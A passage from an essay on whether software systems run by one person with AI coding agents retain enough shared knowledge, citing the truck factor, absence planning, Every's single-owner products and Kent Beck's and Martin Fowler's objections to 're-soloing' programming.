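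Wheeler offers no new data, and the conclusion is too strong. People who accept a lot of code in one part of a system probably still know more about that part than people who have never opened it, so accepting code may still be a sign of knowing it, though a weaker one. But Wheeler does make a testable prediction, that a system whose developers understand it poorly will take longer to repair than expected from its truck factor, even when that factor is high.

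Two papers differ on how far written records and agents could replace what Emil knew. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) recommends writing down what experienced developers know, since the same notes can teach the next agent and the next developer. It also asks why developers would help to train a possible replacement, and leaves open who owns the notes. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* is more sceptical, citing a study in which context files did not generally help agents complete tasks and made the agents about a fifth more expensive to run. It argues that agents can work out most things from the code and need only a small set of facts that aren't in it, which are useful only while they are true.

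Companies can also misjudge how much of the knowledge they have captured. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026) reports that Ford Motor lost critical knowledge when it tried to replace people with AI, and is now trying to rehire senior engineers. An agent can help a successor with the code, but that may not make the successor competent. In a randomised study described in *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026), developers who learned an unfamiliar library with AI help later scored lower on understanding it and finding faults than those who learned without it.

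An active project can hide all this. *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (2026) warns that agents can maintain or even increase activity on a project while one maintainer still holds all the knowledge and authority. Emil's program would look healthy from outside until he resigned.

Wang and Liu advise planning separately for an owner's departure and an owner's absence. After a departure, a successor must be able to find the current version, get the permissions, stop any dangerous agents and restore the service. During an absence, the system has to keep running safely, or wait, without anyone taking it over. If each of the six owners is away on one working day in ten, independently of the others, all six are at work on 0.9⁶, or 53 per cent, of working days. On the other 47 per cent, at least one system has nobody at work who knows it. If a team of five shared a system and each member was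 away as often, all five would be away on the same day once in 100,000 working days.

Adding people doesn't guarantee that knowledge of a system lasts, though. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, quotes the researcher Margaret-Anne Storey on a team of students who, seven or eight weeks into a course, could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. None of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together. They had been working quickly and had stopped building a shared understanding of the system.

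### Is one person with ten agents a team?

The best-documented case for sole ownership comes from Every, a media and software company that practises it. In *The Two-slice Team* (2026), its chief executive, Dan Shipper, argues that a team can now be small enough to feed with two slices of pizza, meaning one person. Each of Every's four software products has one person running it, and agents write 99 per cent of the code. The company's dictation app has 143,000 lines of code and about 30,000 uses a day, and Shipper estimates that its owner does work that used to take three or four people.

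These owners don't work alone. Every's design, growth and marketing staff move between products, and a senior engineer works on the email product a few days a week, on problems that AI can't solve in one go. Shipper says newcomers can join this way because AI teaches them an unfamiliar product in minutes, so the owner doesn't have to explain it. The essay has no figures on faults and no account of what happened when an owner left. Every also sells software for working with AI.

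The findings on minor contributors at Microsoft also favour a clear owner, but those owners had colleagues, and owning a system without any is different. Kent Beck made this objection at the Pragmatic Summit in February 2026, in a conversation with Martin Fowler that Orosz hosted and reproduces in *Cycles of disruption in the tech industry* (2026). Beck developed extreme programming, in which programmers talk to each other for hours a day. He imagined replacing a team of 50 with five people who "don't have to talk to each other" and have ten agents each, and said this was not the same as having the team.

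Orosz attributes the remark to Beck, though it also circulates under Fowler's name. Beck calls the trend the "re-soloing" of programming. Some programmers say that running six agents amounts to managing a team, but Beck replies that they are using six tools at once. A colleague, unlike a tool, sees things slightly differently and has a different level of energy that day. In *Can Genies Break Down Silos?* (2026), an unpolished post from the same month, Beck writes that the "natural" use of AI is to isolate people who already suffer from isolation, and that teams of one are a "technical solution to a human problem."

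In *Fragments*, published on 13 February, Fowler asked whether AI would shrink the two-pizza team, one small enough to be fed by two pizzas, or let a team of the same size do much more. Fowler leaned towards the second, because a team of that size balances the benefits of collaboration against the effort of coordination. On stage, Fowler doubted that one person with many agents was necessarily the right answer, and wanted to see reports of two people directing agents together. Beck had tried this and liked it. The pauses while the AI worked left time to discuss names and next steps, and Beck was sorry when faster models shortened them.

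Both speakers are known for methods built on collaboration, and neither offered measurements. The closest evidence, the Procter & Gamble experiment, supports Shipper on average quality and Beck on the very best proposals. The experiment lasted a day, so it can't show whether a colleague is worth more after three years, when the design has to change or its owner is ill.

Shipper wants to save the hours a team spends keeping itself informed, the 60 in the furniture company's table, while Beck values those hours because people change each other's minds in them. Neither deals with the 30 hours between systems, where Conway's law still applies and a late payment can go unresolved if an owner doesn't raise it. Debois, in the talk on coding agents, would give agents the well-defined tasks and have people discuss the product and architecture decisions that are still open. Dana's agents could then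 add the "expired" status to the shop this afternoon, once Dana and Emil had agreed what to do with money that arrives late.
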